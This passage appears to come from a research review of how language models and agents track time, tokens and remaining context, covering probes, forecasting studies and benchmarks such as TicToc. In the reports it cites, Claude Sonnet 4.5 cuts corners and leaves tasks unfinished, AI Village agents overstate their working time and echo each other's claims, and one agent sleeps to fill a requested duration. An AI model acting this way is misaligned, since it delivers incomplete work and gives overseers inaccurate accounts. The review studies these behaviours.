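A model might also track how much of its own response is left. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained linear probes to read the number of remaining tokens from a model's internal state. For Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems, the probe's average error was 37 tokens, compared with 70 for always guessing the median. Estimating the length once, at the end of the prompt, and counting down gave an average error of 44, so the internal state gains information about the remaining length as the model writes.

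Merzouk and colleagues also pushed the internal state along the probe's direction during generation. Depending on the direction and strength of the push, the average response ranged from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 without it. They point out that this shows the direction can control length, but doesn't show that the model normally uses it. They did not test random directions, which might also have changed the length. At Dai and Fan's final token, by contrast, the count was readable but changing it had no effect.

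*Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes can estimate which tenth of its written reasoning a model has reached.

The model that comes closest to having a progress signal of its own generates text differently. A diffusion language model starts with a response made up entirely of blanks and fills them in over many passes, not necessarily from left to right. Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Clocks*, studied two such models, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream, neither of which receives the number of the current pass. They trained probes to read the fraction of blanks already filled,

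*τ* = 1 − (blanks remaining / length of the response).

In LLaDA, the probes used the internal state of a single token and explained more than half of the variation in *τ* at every layer. They were small neural networks, which can do some of the computation themselves, so this result alone is weaker evidence than a linear probe would give. Averaging the states at each stage of progress gave firmer evidence, because the averages formed an orderly curve that varied mostly along one dimension.

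Rulli and colleagues then replaced the average state for the current stage with the average for another. In the late layers, shifting the signal towards the end of the process made the model more confident in its choice of words, and shifting it towards the beginning made it less confident. Random changes of the same size had no consistent effect. In the early layers, the models largely corrected the change before it reached the output, which suggests that they recompute their progress at several depths.

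They can do so because the blanks are in the input. The proportion of blanks is an explicit clock, like a progress bar. The signal tracks how much of the text has been filled in rather than the number of passes. A model that fills two blanks in each of 50 passes and one that fills a single blank in each of 100 both reach *τ* = 0.5 when half the blanks are filled.

### Steps across an agent's episode

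These counts all cover a piece of text or the generation of one response, but a count of an agent's steps would have to run across many responses. If the model estimated its step count by looking back at earlier text, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when counting characters, the estimate could also become inaccurate whenever the harness compacts the transcript.

Researchers have begun to probe language agents during their episodes, but for other quantities. The probes in *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) read success or failure at each step. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), probes predict the outcome of a run from the agent's internal state after turns 1, 3, 5 and 10. In *Plans Fade Fast* (2026), a probe predicts how strongly an agent's initial plan still affects its internal state during simulated household tasks. It reaches an R²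 of 0.85, compared with 0.58 for a prediction from the step number alone. The study uses the step number as a baseline and does not test whether the agent's internal state contains it. *ChronoState* (2026) instead feeds elapsed seconds from an external clock into a model's hidden layers.

Counting ability may matter for long tasks. Dai and Fan found that models with higher counting limits also complete longer tasks in tests by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can handle. The partial correlation, controlling for general capability, was 0.74. However, it is based on only 24 models, and Dai and Fan found it while screening 66 benchmarks. It remains significant after correction for that screening, but it doesn't show that agents count their steps.

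A probe for elapsed steps would be easy to train, but its results would be easy to misread. In run A from the first section, each step adds about 250 tokens, so a probe trained only on runs like it could score perfectly by dividing the transcript's length by 250. Dai and Fan's results suggest that a model can represent count and length separately. When they mixed the items to be counted with other items, the count and the total length were readable along nearly perpendicular directions. Run B would show whether the probe had learned to read the step count or the length, because a probe that relied on length would output 400 steps instead of 40.

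## Run times that language models estimate from text length and timestamps

An agent's estimate of how long it has worked may depend only on the length of its transcript, as may a probe's estimate of its step count. An experimenter can check this by changing the text the agent reads and seeing whether the estimate changes. In experiments so far, estimates depend heavily on how much text there is and whether it contains timestamps.

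### Judging which response took longer

Wang and colleagues proposed the token-time hypothesis, which holds that language models treat tokens as units of time and infer how much real time has passed from the length and order of the text. To test it, they took 300 pairs of chatbot responses from a public collection. The responses in each pair answered the same user prompt, but one was much longer. Six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters then judged which response had taken longer to generate. Their prompt stated that one model had written both responses at a constant speed, so the correct answer was always the longer response.

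Given only the text, the models were right 67% to 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another language model sorted the reasons they gave. Between 26% and 44% concerned content, such as the complexity of the topic, and most of the rest concerned length. In five of the six models, answers that cited content were less often correct. When the prompt included the token counts and a statement that time is proportional to tokens, accuracy rose to 93% to 100%.

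*Don't Wait to Reply* (2026) found that generation time grew almost linearly with the number of tokens in several models, so length is a sensible cue for the run time of a single response. But each of the six models was judging two finished texts that other models had written. High accuracy shows that a model associates longer text with longer generation time, but not that it uses this association to estimate how long its own work takes.

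### Timestamps that contradict length

Wang and colleagues then added a log of when each response started and finished. The log showed the longer response taking more time in some versions and less time in others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Information in the prompt | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 72B | DeepSeek-R1 70B (distilled) | QwQ 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
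| Text alone | 67 | 80 | 91 | 84 | 88 | 92 |
| Text and token counts | 93 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Timestamps that agree with length | 81 | 77 | 93 | 97 | 99 | 99 |
| Timestamps that contradict length | 27 | 48 | 74 | 83 | 98 | 99 |
| Contradictory timestamps and token counts | 13 | 16 | 40 | 49 | 94 | 99 |

The last two rows are a cue-conflict test, a method from the study of human perception. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes the usual form, in which experimenters give a model two slightly conflicting cues to the same quantity and calculate from its answer how much weight it gave each. If one cue indicates 40 seconds, the other indicates 50, and the model answers 48, the second cue has a weight of 0.8.

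Wang and colleagues' version is coarser because the model can only choose A or B. Suppose response A is five paragraphs long and its log runs from 14:00:00 to 14:00:04, while response B is one sentence with a log from 09:30:00 to 09:30:15. Judging by length, A took longer, but the logs show that B did. Wang and colleagues counted B as correct, since a log records the time directly. Accuracy in these two rows is therefore the percentage of answers that agreed with the logs, and all the other answers agreed with length.

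When given both timestamps and token counts, Qwen 7B, the weakest model, matched the timestamps in only 13% of its answers. QwQ 32B, which was trained to reason at length before answering, matched them in 99%. Some of the weaker models' errors could have come from subtracting times incorrectly. But adding token counts cut Llama 70B's accuracy from 74% to 40% without making the subtraction any harder, so the counts must have led it to rely more on text length.

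The reasons models gave did not reliably show which cues they used. In the last condition, Llama 70B cited the timestamps in 93% of its answers, but in 57% of those answers it chose the response that the timestamps showed to be quicker.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models act on the link between tokens and time. When users wrote that they were in a hurry, average response length fell by 5.5% to 10.6% on three sets of questions, with little loss of accuracy. As they point out, "quick" and "brief" are close in meaning, so a model could shorten its answer without connecting tokens to seconds. In their other experiment, models had to find a bomb on a grid before it exploded, and every token of reasoning used up simulated time. Two of the four models wrote less as time ran out. But the input gave the remaining seconds at every move, so the models had an explicit clock to follow.

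### Forecasts before the task begins

An agent that forecasts its own run time has to predict how much it will write, how fast it will write, and how long its tools will take, because it has no transcript to measure yet. Garikaparthi asked four models to forecast their run times on 68 tasks, from writing "hello world" to building a regular-expression engine, and then timed the models.

GPT-5's median forecast was 6.1 times the true duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The paper's headline figure of four to seven times comes from the mean ratios, which were 7.0 for GPT-5 and 4.4 for GPT-4o. Two small open models underestimated instead, with median forecasts of 0.55 and 0.78 times the true duration, and their forecasts did not correlate significantly with the true durations.

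Garikaparthi argues that models know from their training text how long tasks take people, but have no information about their own speed. The results at different levels of reasoning effort support this. GPT-5's median overestimate fell from 7.8 times at minimal effort to 3.8 times at high effort, because more reasoning made the runs longer and brought them closer to the human-scale forecasts. Qwen3-8B already underestimated its run times, so longer runs made its error larger. With written reasoning switched on, it produced three to five times as many tokens but made no allowance for them in its forecasts, and its median ratio of forecast to actual time fell from 0.78 to 0.59.

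The models nearly always identified which of two randomly paired tasks would take longer, but many of those pairs differed in duration by a factor of two to four. Garikaparthi therefore assembled 26 pairs that were harder to judge. In 11 of them, the task that looked more difficult ran faster. For example, writing FizzBuzz, a standard beginner's program, took 4.7 seconds, while swapping two variables took 20.3 seconds. In general, the tasks that looked harder required short, structured output and those that looked easier invited open-ended writing, so duration depended on output length rather than difficulty.

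GPT-5 chose correctly in only 2 of these 11 pairs. Garikaparthi concludes that the model used difficulty as a stand-in for duration, but the evidence for this is weak. A model that guessed would do this badly 3.3% of the time, and since four models took the test, the chance that at least one would do this badly by guessing is about one in eight. The other three models got 5 or 6 pairs right, about what guessing would produce. In four of the pairs, the two times were within 8% of each other, so a wrong choice there means little.

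Estimates made after a task were no better, even though the prompt quoted the model's response. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that took 19. Wang and colleagues only asked models to rank two texts by length. Converting a length into seconds also requires an estimate of the model's writing speed.

Garikaparthi repeated the test with six tasks that required tools, such as debugging a project or building a web page. The paper reports that forecasts were off by a factor of 5 to 10. That fits five of GPT-5's six forecasts; the sixth was 26 times too long. It fits none of GPT-4o's forecasts, which ranged from 0.4 to 15 times the true duration. GPT-4o completed only two of the six tasks, and four of its runs lasted between 609 and 616 seconds, so a ten-minute limit probably ended them. Its answers of "30 seconds" for ten-minute runs therefore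 probably came from stalled runs, which can take a long time while adding little to the transcript.

### Forecasts by coding agents

*Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* (August 2026) reports the first results of the AgentTime study, which tests newer models in Claude Code and Codex on much longer tasks. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the tasks' time limits and ran a timer outside the agent's environment. On 235 tasks, forecasts by Anthropic's Fable 5 were about 3 times too long, and those by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were about 7 times too long.

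The average ratio between forecast and actual run times can make an agent look well calibrated even if it gives nearly the same forecast every time. In a pilot study, agents had to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, and forecast before starting how many minutes they would need. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both forecast roughly an hour and a half for most programs. Opus 4.8 looked well calibrated because its runs happened to average 85 minutes. GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes, so a similar forecast was about four times too long.

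To measure how far forecasts respond to the task, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted the line

log *F* = *α* + *β* log *T*,

where *F* is the forecast and *T* the actual run time. The slope *β* was 0.24 for Opus 4.8 and 0.19 for GPT-5.5.

If one program takes 10 minutes to rebuild and another takes 160, a slope of 1 means that the second forecast is 16 times the first. With a slope of 0.24, the second forecast is only 16^0.24 ≈ 1.9 times the first, and with a slope of 0.19, it is 1.7 times the first. At a slope of 0.24, an agent that forecasts 60 minutes for the short job would forecast about 117 for the long one. The first forecast is six times the true time, and the second is about a quarter too short. Forecasts with a slope of 1 can also be inaccurate, for example if they are always double the true time.

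Low slopes arise when a forecaster mixes evidence about the task with a standing guess. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, fitted a model of this kind to language models' estimates of quantities such as line lengths and the duration of a meeting from its transcript:

estimate = *w* × evidence + (1 − *w*) × standing guess.

If the quantities are logarithms of time, *w* is the slope, and Opus 4.8 would be giving a weight of 0.24 to the particular program and 0.76 to its usual hour and a half. Ma and colleagues point out that a pull towards any fixed anchor produces the same straight line, so a low slope is not evidence of careful statistical reasoning.

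A forecaster can also have a low slope because run times are partly unpredictable. According to *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (2026), no one can predict a tool call's run time before the call starts. If half of the variation in log run time comes from differences between tasks and half from chance, even an agent that knows exactly how long each task typically takes would have a slope of only 0.5. Chance may have accounted for much of the variation in the pilot because all the tasks were of one kind.

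In October 2026, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko published results for three agents on a revised suite of 222 tasks. A "typical miss" of 2 in the table means forecasts were typically twice or half the true run time.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median run time | Slope | Average overestimate | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 (Claude Code) | 15 min | 13 min | 0.89 | 1.3× | 2.6× |
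| GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | 15 min | 6 min | 0.89 | 3× | 3.8× |
| GPT-6 Astra (Codex) | 15 min | 10 min | 1.12 | 1.4× | 2.9× |

The much higher slopes may come from the mix of tasks rather than from better self-knowledge in newer models. The suite includes both multiple-choice questions and large research projects, so an agent can get a slope near 1 by recognising which kind of task it has. Garikaparthi's models had the same advantage with random pairs. The size of the overestimates also depends on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol's overestimate was about sevenfold in August and threefold in October.

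In 4,100 short sessions, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko changed whose time the question asked about. Fable 5's estimates for a skilled professional were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long, so the agents were not simply quoting human work times. Small changes of wording moved the estimates by around 10% or less. But the agents estimated that they would be about ten times as fast as a professional on long tasks and no faster on short ones. In the August results, forecasts were also furthest off on short tasks. Wrongly assuming that an agent answers a quick question at human speed would produce the same error.

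### Estimates after the task, with clocks removed in stages

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents under five conditions how many minutes a finished run had taken, to find out what these estimates depend on.

| Condition | What the agent had |
|---|---|
| Clock tool | The finished session, its usual tools, and a tool that returned the elapsed time |
| Usual tools | The finished session and its usual tools |
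| No tools | The finished session with every tool switched off |
| Replayed transcript | A reconstructed transcript, sent to the model without the harness |
| Scrubbed transcript | A reconstructed transcript without timestamps or other time cues |

In August, estimates were almost always right with the clock tool and a few percent off with the usual tools. They were slightly worse without tools and clearly worse with a replayed transcript. The error then doubled when the team removed the timestamps.

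The October version used 23 tasks and collected two answers per run in each condition. This time, estimates changed little until the last stage, when GPT-5.6 Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to a factor of 5.38. For a 10-minute run, that is like answering 54 minutes instead of 10.7. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both ended with typical errors of a factor of about 2.6, roughly 1.9 and 2.5 times their earlier errors, respectively.

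Timestamps clearly matter, but the last stage also removed the models' encrypted reasoning, and with it some of the text whose length could have served as a cue. This loss would matter most on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where reasoning makes up most of a run. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from these questions. Without them, the typical misses on scrubbed transcripts were 1.4 for Astra, 1.7 for Sol and 2.0 for Fable.

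Those figures suggest that agents can estimate fairly well how long a tool-using run took from its text alone. But only 13 tasks remain without the science questions, and if their run times were similar, an agent that always gave the same answer could have done as well. Astra at first declined to give a number in 29 of 46 scrubbed cases, which was reasonable because the transcripts had no timestamps. It gave one when the team asked again for a best estimate.

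Idle time is even harder to estimate because waiting adds no text. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* gives an example from AI Village, a long-running project in which several agents share tasks on computers. The agents' reports of working time were accurate when timestamps were present. Across 6,070 pauses when agents chose to wait, the gap between estimated and actual time more than doubled.

The agents also copied each other. After an agent had seen another's estimate, its own was within 2 minutes of it, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases. One agent claimed "80+ minutes" of work when the true figure was 74. A second agent confirmed the claim within 25 seconds, and a third then repeated it.

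### Whether the leftover correlation shows time tracking

One result in *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* seems to support a sense of time beyond these cues. Transcript length had a correlation of 0.91 with run time, as noted in the first section. After controlling for length, the estimates that agents made within their sessions still had a correlation of 0.4 with run time, which suggested that agents do more than count tokens.

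Controlling for length amounts to comparing runs whose transcripts are equally long, and asking whether the ones with higher estimates really took longer. With *T* for run time, *E* for the estimate and *L* for length, the leftover or partial correlation is

*r*(*T*, *E* given *L*) = (*r*_TE − *r*_TL *r*_EL) / √[(1 − *r*_TL²)(1 − *r*_EL²)].

A correlation of 0.91 means length accounts for 0.91², or 83%, of the variation in run time. A correlation of 0.4 with the remaining 17% accounts for 16% of it, or about 3% of the total.

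The figure is also sensitive to how closely the estimates follow length. In October, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reported that agents' estimates in Claude Code had a correlation of 0.86 with run time, slightly below the 0.91 for length. The correlation left after accounting for length would be 0.40 if the estimates correlated with length at 0.85, but 0.23 if they correlated at 0.90. In Codex, the estimates also correlated with run time slightly less than length did, at 0.48 against 0.52. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko now say that these correlations do not establish whether the estimates add any information beyond length.

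Even a reliable correlation of 0.4 would have explanations other than time tracking. The most obvious is that the agents used timestamps, which were still in the transcript when they made these estimates. An agent that subtracted one timestamp from another could estimate run time more accurately than text length alone would allow, which would produce a correlation that remains after accounting for length.

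The October paper measures length by counting visible events, which could also make an agent seem to use more than length to judge time. An agent that judged time by tokens would correctly rate run B in the first section as longer than run A, although both had 40 steps. A statistical control for the number of events would not account for that success, even though the agent relied only on the length of the text.

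Agents could also estimate run times from what they know about the work. If two transcripts are equally long but one contains a full test suite and the other only file listings, an agent can guess that the first took longer. A person who read the transcripts the next day could make the same guess.

The leftover correlation cannot reflect a direct sense of seconds, since a wait like the one in run C affects the model only if the text records it. To find out which parts of the text the estimates depend on, an experimenter could first recalculate the leftover correlation on scrubbed transcripts. If it fell to zero, timestamps would be the likely explanation. If it didn't, the experimenter would still have to separate the effects of tokens, steps and the content of the work. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* reports that estimates kept the runs in roughly the right order even after redaction,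 but the estimates could have relied on length, which redaction largely preserves. An experiment designed without clocks from the start would avoid some of this work.

### Working for a set time

Researchers can also judge an agent's sense of time by when it stops working. In October, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work on each task for a stated time, with a clock available throughout. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Fable 5.1 in 4%. When they swapped the harnesses of Astra and Fable on a subset of tasks, most of the gap remained.

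Fable's errors look like Vierordt's law, the human tendency to err towards the middle of a range of durations. Fable worked too long on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. But when the team asked for 16 times as much time on the same task, it worked only 1.9 times as long, compared with 12.1 times for Astra. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. An agent can produce the human pattern while ignoring the requested time. If a task needs 10 minutes, the agent will work twice as long as requested when asked for 5 minutes and half as long when asked for 20.

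One run shows how much Fable depended on the clock. Asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the time. It then began counting the 75 seconds from that reading and answered 15 minutes after the start. Astra could also check the clock, so its punctuality doesn't show an internal sense of time. In 14 of the 158 runs the team could classify, Astra appeared to finish the task and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up.

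Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had two copies of a model negotiate a job offer under a time limit of 4 to 6 minutes. Each message used up time at a simulated speaking rate of 150 words a minute. When the agents learned the limit only at the start, GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 4% of negotiations, compared with 32% when each message also included the seconds left. When the limit was instead on the number of turns, which an agent can count in the transcript, it reached a deal at least 98% of the time.

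Repeatedly reminding the agents to act with urgency, without giving them a number, helped even more than the countdown did. The countdown's benefit therefore doesn't prove that the agents had lost track of time. They may have had some idea of the time and failed to act on it.

In later runs, Sehgal and colleagues told the agents to work out the elapsed time themselves before each move. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal.

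| Model | Limit stated once | Told to track time | Given a countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2 | 36 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43 | 56 | 70 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16 | 14 | 35 |

The prompt stated the speaking rate, which agents usually lack and need to convert text to seconds. At 150 words a minute, a 93-word message takes about 37 seconds, so an agent could add up the time the conversation had taken and subtract it from the limit. The instruction to do this helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest more than the countdown did. GPT-5-mini had the same information but did slightly worse with the instruction than without it.

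## Whether agents act on the time that has passed between messages

An experimenter can score when an agent stops working, and also whether it looks something up again because its information may be out of date. Like a pigeon's peck, the decision to check is evidence that doesn't depend on a self-report. Suppose a user asks an assistant how long the airport security queue is and later returns with a follow-up question. The assistant can reuse its earlier answer after three minutes, but it should check again after three hours.

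The gap between messages adds nothing to the model's input, because no computation runs while the user is away. To train models on silence, *TIME* (Das, 2026) had to write it into the conversation as "ticks", messages that contain only a timestamp. Tests of stale information also have to supply the time somehow, so they measure whether an agent uses a stated time, not whether it can track time without being told.

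### How TicToc sets up the choice

*Temporal Blindness in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) introduced TicToc, a collection of test conversations that end in such a choice. The published version, *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (July 2026), raised the number of scenarios from 34 to 76 and the number of models from 12 to 18.

The team wrote one sample conversation for each scenario, and GPT-4o generated more like it. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent could answer from the result of an earlier tool call, if that result still held. GPT-4.1 and then the team removed unsuitable conversations, such as those whose last message hinted at a new tool call. This left 725 conversations in the first version and 1,864 in the published one.

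Every conversation has three versions that differ only in when the last message arrives. The table shows the average gaps in the first version.

| How fast the information changes | Example | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | Airline baggage rules | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Moderately | Airport security queue | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Quickly | Live auction price | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

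Three minutes is a short gap for a security queue and a fairly long one for an auction, so an agent could know the gap exactly and still choose badly because it misjudged how fast the information changes.

People's preferences define the right choice. In the first version, six people judged every conversation at every time gap, and Cheng and colleagues kept only the cases where at least five agreed. This excluded more than a third of the cases, so the models' scores come from cases that people found fairly clear. People wanted a new tool call in 1,147 of the remaining cases and no call in 232.

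For the published version, at least five people rated each case on a four-point scale. They were told to consider both the gap and the speed of change. A badge beside the last message showed them the elapsed time, so the human standard also depends on being shown the time. The team discarded submissions from people who repeatedly wanted a new call after a short gap but not after a long one, so the human answers are orderly partly because of this selection.

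### Scores with and without timestamps

A model's score averages its success in the two groups of cases. If *h* is how often it makes a new call when people want one, and *f* how often it does so when they don't, then

agreement = ½(*h* + 1 − *f*) = ½ + ½(*h* − *f*).

A model that always calls the tool, or never calls it, scores 50%. Without timestamps, most of the 12 models in the first version scored slightly more than that, and the best scored just over 60%. With timestamps, the best scored just over 65%, a difference of about 30 percentage points between *h* and *f*. Several small models did worse with timestamps than without. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well score higher. The 18 models in the published version also agreed poorly with people, whether the information changed slowly or quickly.

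The scores without timestamps don't measure a sense of time. Suppose people want a new tool call after three hours but not after three minutes. Without timestamps, the two versions of the conversation are identical, so a model makes the call with the same probability *p* in both, and its expected score on the pair is ½(*p* + 1 − *p*) = 50%. To score higher overall, it must use differences between conversations, for example by rechecking auction prices more often than baggage rules.

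Adding timestamps made every model call tools more often in both groups. If *h* rises from 60% to 80% and *f* from 40% to 60%, the score stays at 60%. Much of the timestamps' effect was to make the models more likely to call tools, regardless of how much time had passed between messages.

Poor arithmetic explains little of the shortfall. When Cheng and colleagues stated the elapsed time outright, so that the models had nothing to subtract, most did no better than with timestamps alone, and a few gained between 1 and 4 percentage points. The models may have been wrong about how fast a queue changes, or given different weight to avoiding an unnecessary call. An assistant that rechecks the queue after three minutes could be cautious rather than bad at timing. A pigeon learns from food rewards which responses work, whereas the main test gives a model no feedback about what people prefer.

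Reminding the models to be aware of the elapsed time had almost no effect. A longer prompt with examples, such as checking ski conditions again after hours but not after minutes, helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but most other models little or not at all. The models already had the timestamps, so part of the problem, at least for o3 and o4-mini, was that they lacked information about what people expected.

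The models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when Cheng and colleagues compared cases with similar gaps. They may have taken length for elapsed time, as some models did when judging which response had taken longer to write. But the comparison doesn't hold the scenario fixed, so the increase could also come from differences between scenarios, or from longer conversations containing more tool calls to imitate.

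### What preference training changed

Cheng and colleagues then trained five small models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, on people's choices. They used direct preference optimization, which gives a model pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. For each pair, the training minimizes

loss = −log *σ*(*Δ* − *δ*),

where *σ* is the logistic function and *Δ* measures how far the model has moved towards the preferred response since training began. The margin *δ* is the distance between people's average rating and a tie. On a scale from 0 (answer directly) to 3 (call the tool), a tie is 1.5. A unanimous case therefore has a margin of 1.5, and a case rated 1.6 has a margin of only 0.1, so the clear cases push the model hardest.

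The team trained the models on 50 scenarios and tested them on the other 26. Agreement with people rose even on those 26, so the models had done more than memorize answers. They could have learned to weigh the time between messages against how quickly the information changes, or they could have learned which kinds of information people generally want rechecked. Shuffling the timestamps after training would distinguish these explanations, because only a model that weighs the elapsed time would change its choices.

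### Returning to a conversation after a month

TicToc scores a single decision, so a wrong choice could come from failing to notice the gap or from failing to act on it. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at these steps separately in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*. In one of their conversations, a user books a health check on March 1 for May 6, and the assistant keeps notes on how to prepare. The user comes back on June 5 and asks how to plan the evening, given what the assistant knows. The appointment has passed, and the notes don't show whether the user went.

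Su and colleagues kept the conversation, the notes and the question the same and varied the date of return from 15 days before the event to 120 days after it. The agent could call a clock, and they recorded whether it did, whether it noted in its visible reasoning that the date had passed, and whether it still treated the event as upcoming in its final advice. Another language model judged the advice without being told which condition it came from. They collected 940 responses from five models, four of which show their reasoning.

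Those four models called the clock in 105 of 112 conversations that resumed after the event. Yet in 42 of the 92 cases that the judge could classify, they still gave advice as if the event were upcoming. In the health-check case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash read the clock and noted that May 6 had passed a month earlier, but still told the user to write down the appointment details and go to bed early. The fifth model, qwen3-vl-plus, never called the clock after the event and gave outdated advice in 25 of 26 cases.

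In 342 of 346 responses across three conditions where the date was available, the four models' reasoning included the fact that the event had passed. In 116 of those 342, the final advice was still about preparing for it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B produced 111 of the 116, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a later version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, produced none.

The table uses matched cases after the event to compare agents that had to call the clock themselves with agents that received the time in other ways.

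| What the agent received | Outdated advice with only a clock tool | Outdated advice with this information | Matched cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current date in the user's message | 60% | 24% | 118 |
| A clock reading already in the transcript | 59% | 26% | 124 |
| A note that the event date had passed | 59% | 0% | 123 |

Su and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is working out how the current date relates to the event. That fits poorly with the fact that the models had almost always worked this out in their reasoning. In another condition, the user asked for advice as of a named date 30 days after the event. This made the comparison no easier than the current date did, but none of the 69 classifiable answers was outdated. The note probably worked because it made it hard to ignore that the date had passed, not because it spared the models a calculation.

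The wording of the task may have encouraged the error, since the notes included an old plan to rest "tonight" and try again the next day, the user asked about "tonight", and the agent had little else to base its advice on. Either way, these agents had access to the time and failed to use it. As with pigeons that have to space their responses, a poor result on one task is weak evidence about a subject's sense of time when the same subject does well on another task.

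Removing the outdated plan didn't always lead to sound advice. When the models received the note, 54% of their answers used words associated with having completed the event, although nobody had said that the user attended. The word list used for this count also catches hedged remarks, so the true rate of false assumptions is probably lower.

### Deciding when to check a clock

An agent with a clock tool still has to decide when to check it. In *PM-Bench*, Liu and Gabriel (2026) had eight models play through a simulated week of 80 steps while remembering errands such as sending an email at 11:50. The agents saw the current time only when they asked for it. They acted on time for 46% of the errands that required checking the clock. With automatic reminders every 30 simulated minutes to consider checking the clock, this rose to 60%, but the number of actions that weren't due also rose, from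 199 to 489 across the eight runs.

An agent could count periodic nudges and use them as a crude explicit clock. The timing of its unprompted clock checks would show more about whether it tracks elapsed time. An agent with some sense of how far the day had advanced should rarely check the clock in the morning for an evening errand, and check more often as the due time approaches, much as a pigeon on a fixed-interval schedule pecks more as food becomes due. Liu and Gabriel report how many checks the agents made, which doesn't show whether they made them at the right times.

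### A model known to have a clock

An agent may fail a timing test because of a flaw in the agent or in the test. Experimenters therefore use a positive control, a case known to have the property that the test is meant to detect. *ChronoState* provides one for the use of elapsed time. Its text prompt describes a situation, such as a stored result that stays valid for ten minutes, and offers four actions. The agent receives the elapsed seconds separately from the text. The right action is to reuse the result after five minutes and to refresh it after thirty.

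The system turns the elapsed time *τ* into 31 numbers: the sine and cosine of *τ*/*T* for 15 values of *T*, from two seconds to a week, plus log(1 + *τ*). These work much like the clocks in a position encoding, except that they advance with seconds instead of tokens. At 35 points in the network, they alter the internal state *h* of a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B:

*h*′ = *h* + *α*(*γh* + *β*).

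Here *γ* and *β* depend on the 31 numbers, and *α* sets how strongly the clock acts at each point. Training starts with *α* at zero, so the clock has no effect at first. It then adjusts only the clock's connections and a small set of added weights, about 0.3% of all parameters.

The trained model chose the right action 93% of the time. Setting the elapsed time to zero lowered its accuracy to 55%, the same as that of a model trained without the clock. Shuffling the elapsed times between examples lowered it further, to 33%, because a wrong clock misleads the model. For example, if the five-minute case receives the thirty-minute value, a model that relies on its clock will refresh a result that is still valid. When the wrong time pointed to a different action among the four choices, the model took that action in 88% to 92% of cases, depending on the training run. Skinner's pigeons behaved similarly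 when they kept following the slit on the key after food had stopped coming.

This is stronger evidence than accuracy alone, because the errors also vary with the elapsed time. The model also followed the hidden time when a timestamp in the text contradicted it, but that result means little because its training had never required it to read timestamps, and it scored 54% when a timestamp was its only cue.

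Written timestamps worked better once a model had learned to use them. The same small model scored 37% before training, with or without a timestamp, and 99% after training on timestamps in the text. A researcher who tested only the untrained model might have concluded that it couldn't handle elapsed time, when it mainly had to learn how to use the timestamps.

*ChronoState* works as a positive control only for a narrow range of tasks. Accuracy fell to 51% on tasks about when a usage quota resets, which the model had seen in training only in combination with other conditions. A test that failed to detect the use of elapsed time on those tasks might still be sound. The model is also given the elapsed time, so it never has to measure it. A test for tracking unstated time needs a different positive control, such as the recurrent agent from 2019, which timed intervals without receiving a frame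 count.

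## Remaining context and situational awareness evaluations

An agent might track how much room it has left in its context window as well as how much time it has spent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, changed how it worked as it neared the window's limit.

Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reports what the AI lab Cognition found when it used Sonnet 4.5. The model summarized its work unprompted and made quicker decisions to finish when it estimated that it was near its context limit. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks incomplete even though it had plenty of space left. It also consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and its wrong estimates were very precise.

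Cognition's remedy is also a rough experiment. It switched on the model's million-token window, which Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* then listed as a beta option, but capped each task at 200,000 tokens. The model went back to working normally. At 150,000 tokens, an agent with a 200,000-token window has 50,000 left, while one with a million-token window has 850,000. The transcript is the same length in both cases, so length alone can't explain why the model hurried in only one of them. The difference more likely came from how much space the model expected to have. But Cognition was fixing a practical problem and did not report how often the model hurried in each mode.

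### Token-budget notices as an explicit clock

Sonnet 4.5 received a running count of its remaining space, so it didn't have to work this out from the transcript. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the API (the interface through which developers send requests to the model) gives the model the size of its window at the start of every request. After each tool call, the API adds an updated count, for example 35,000 tokens used out of 200,000, with 165,000 remaining.

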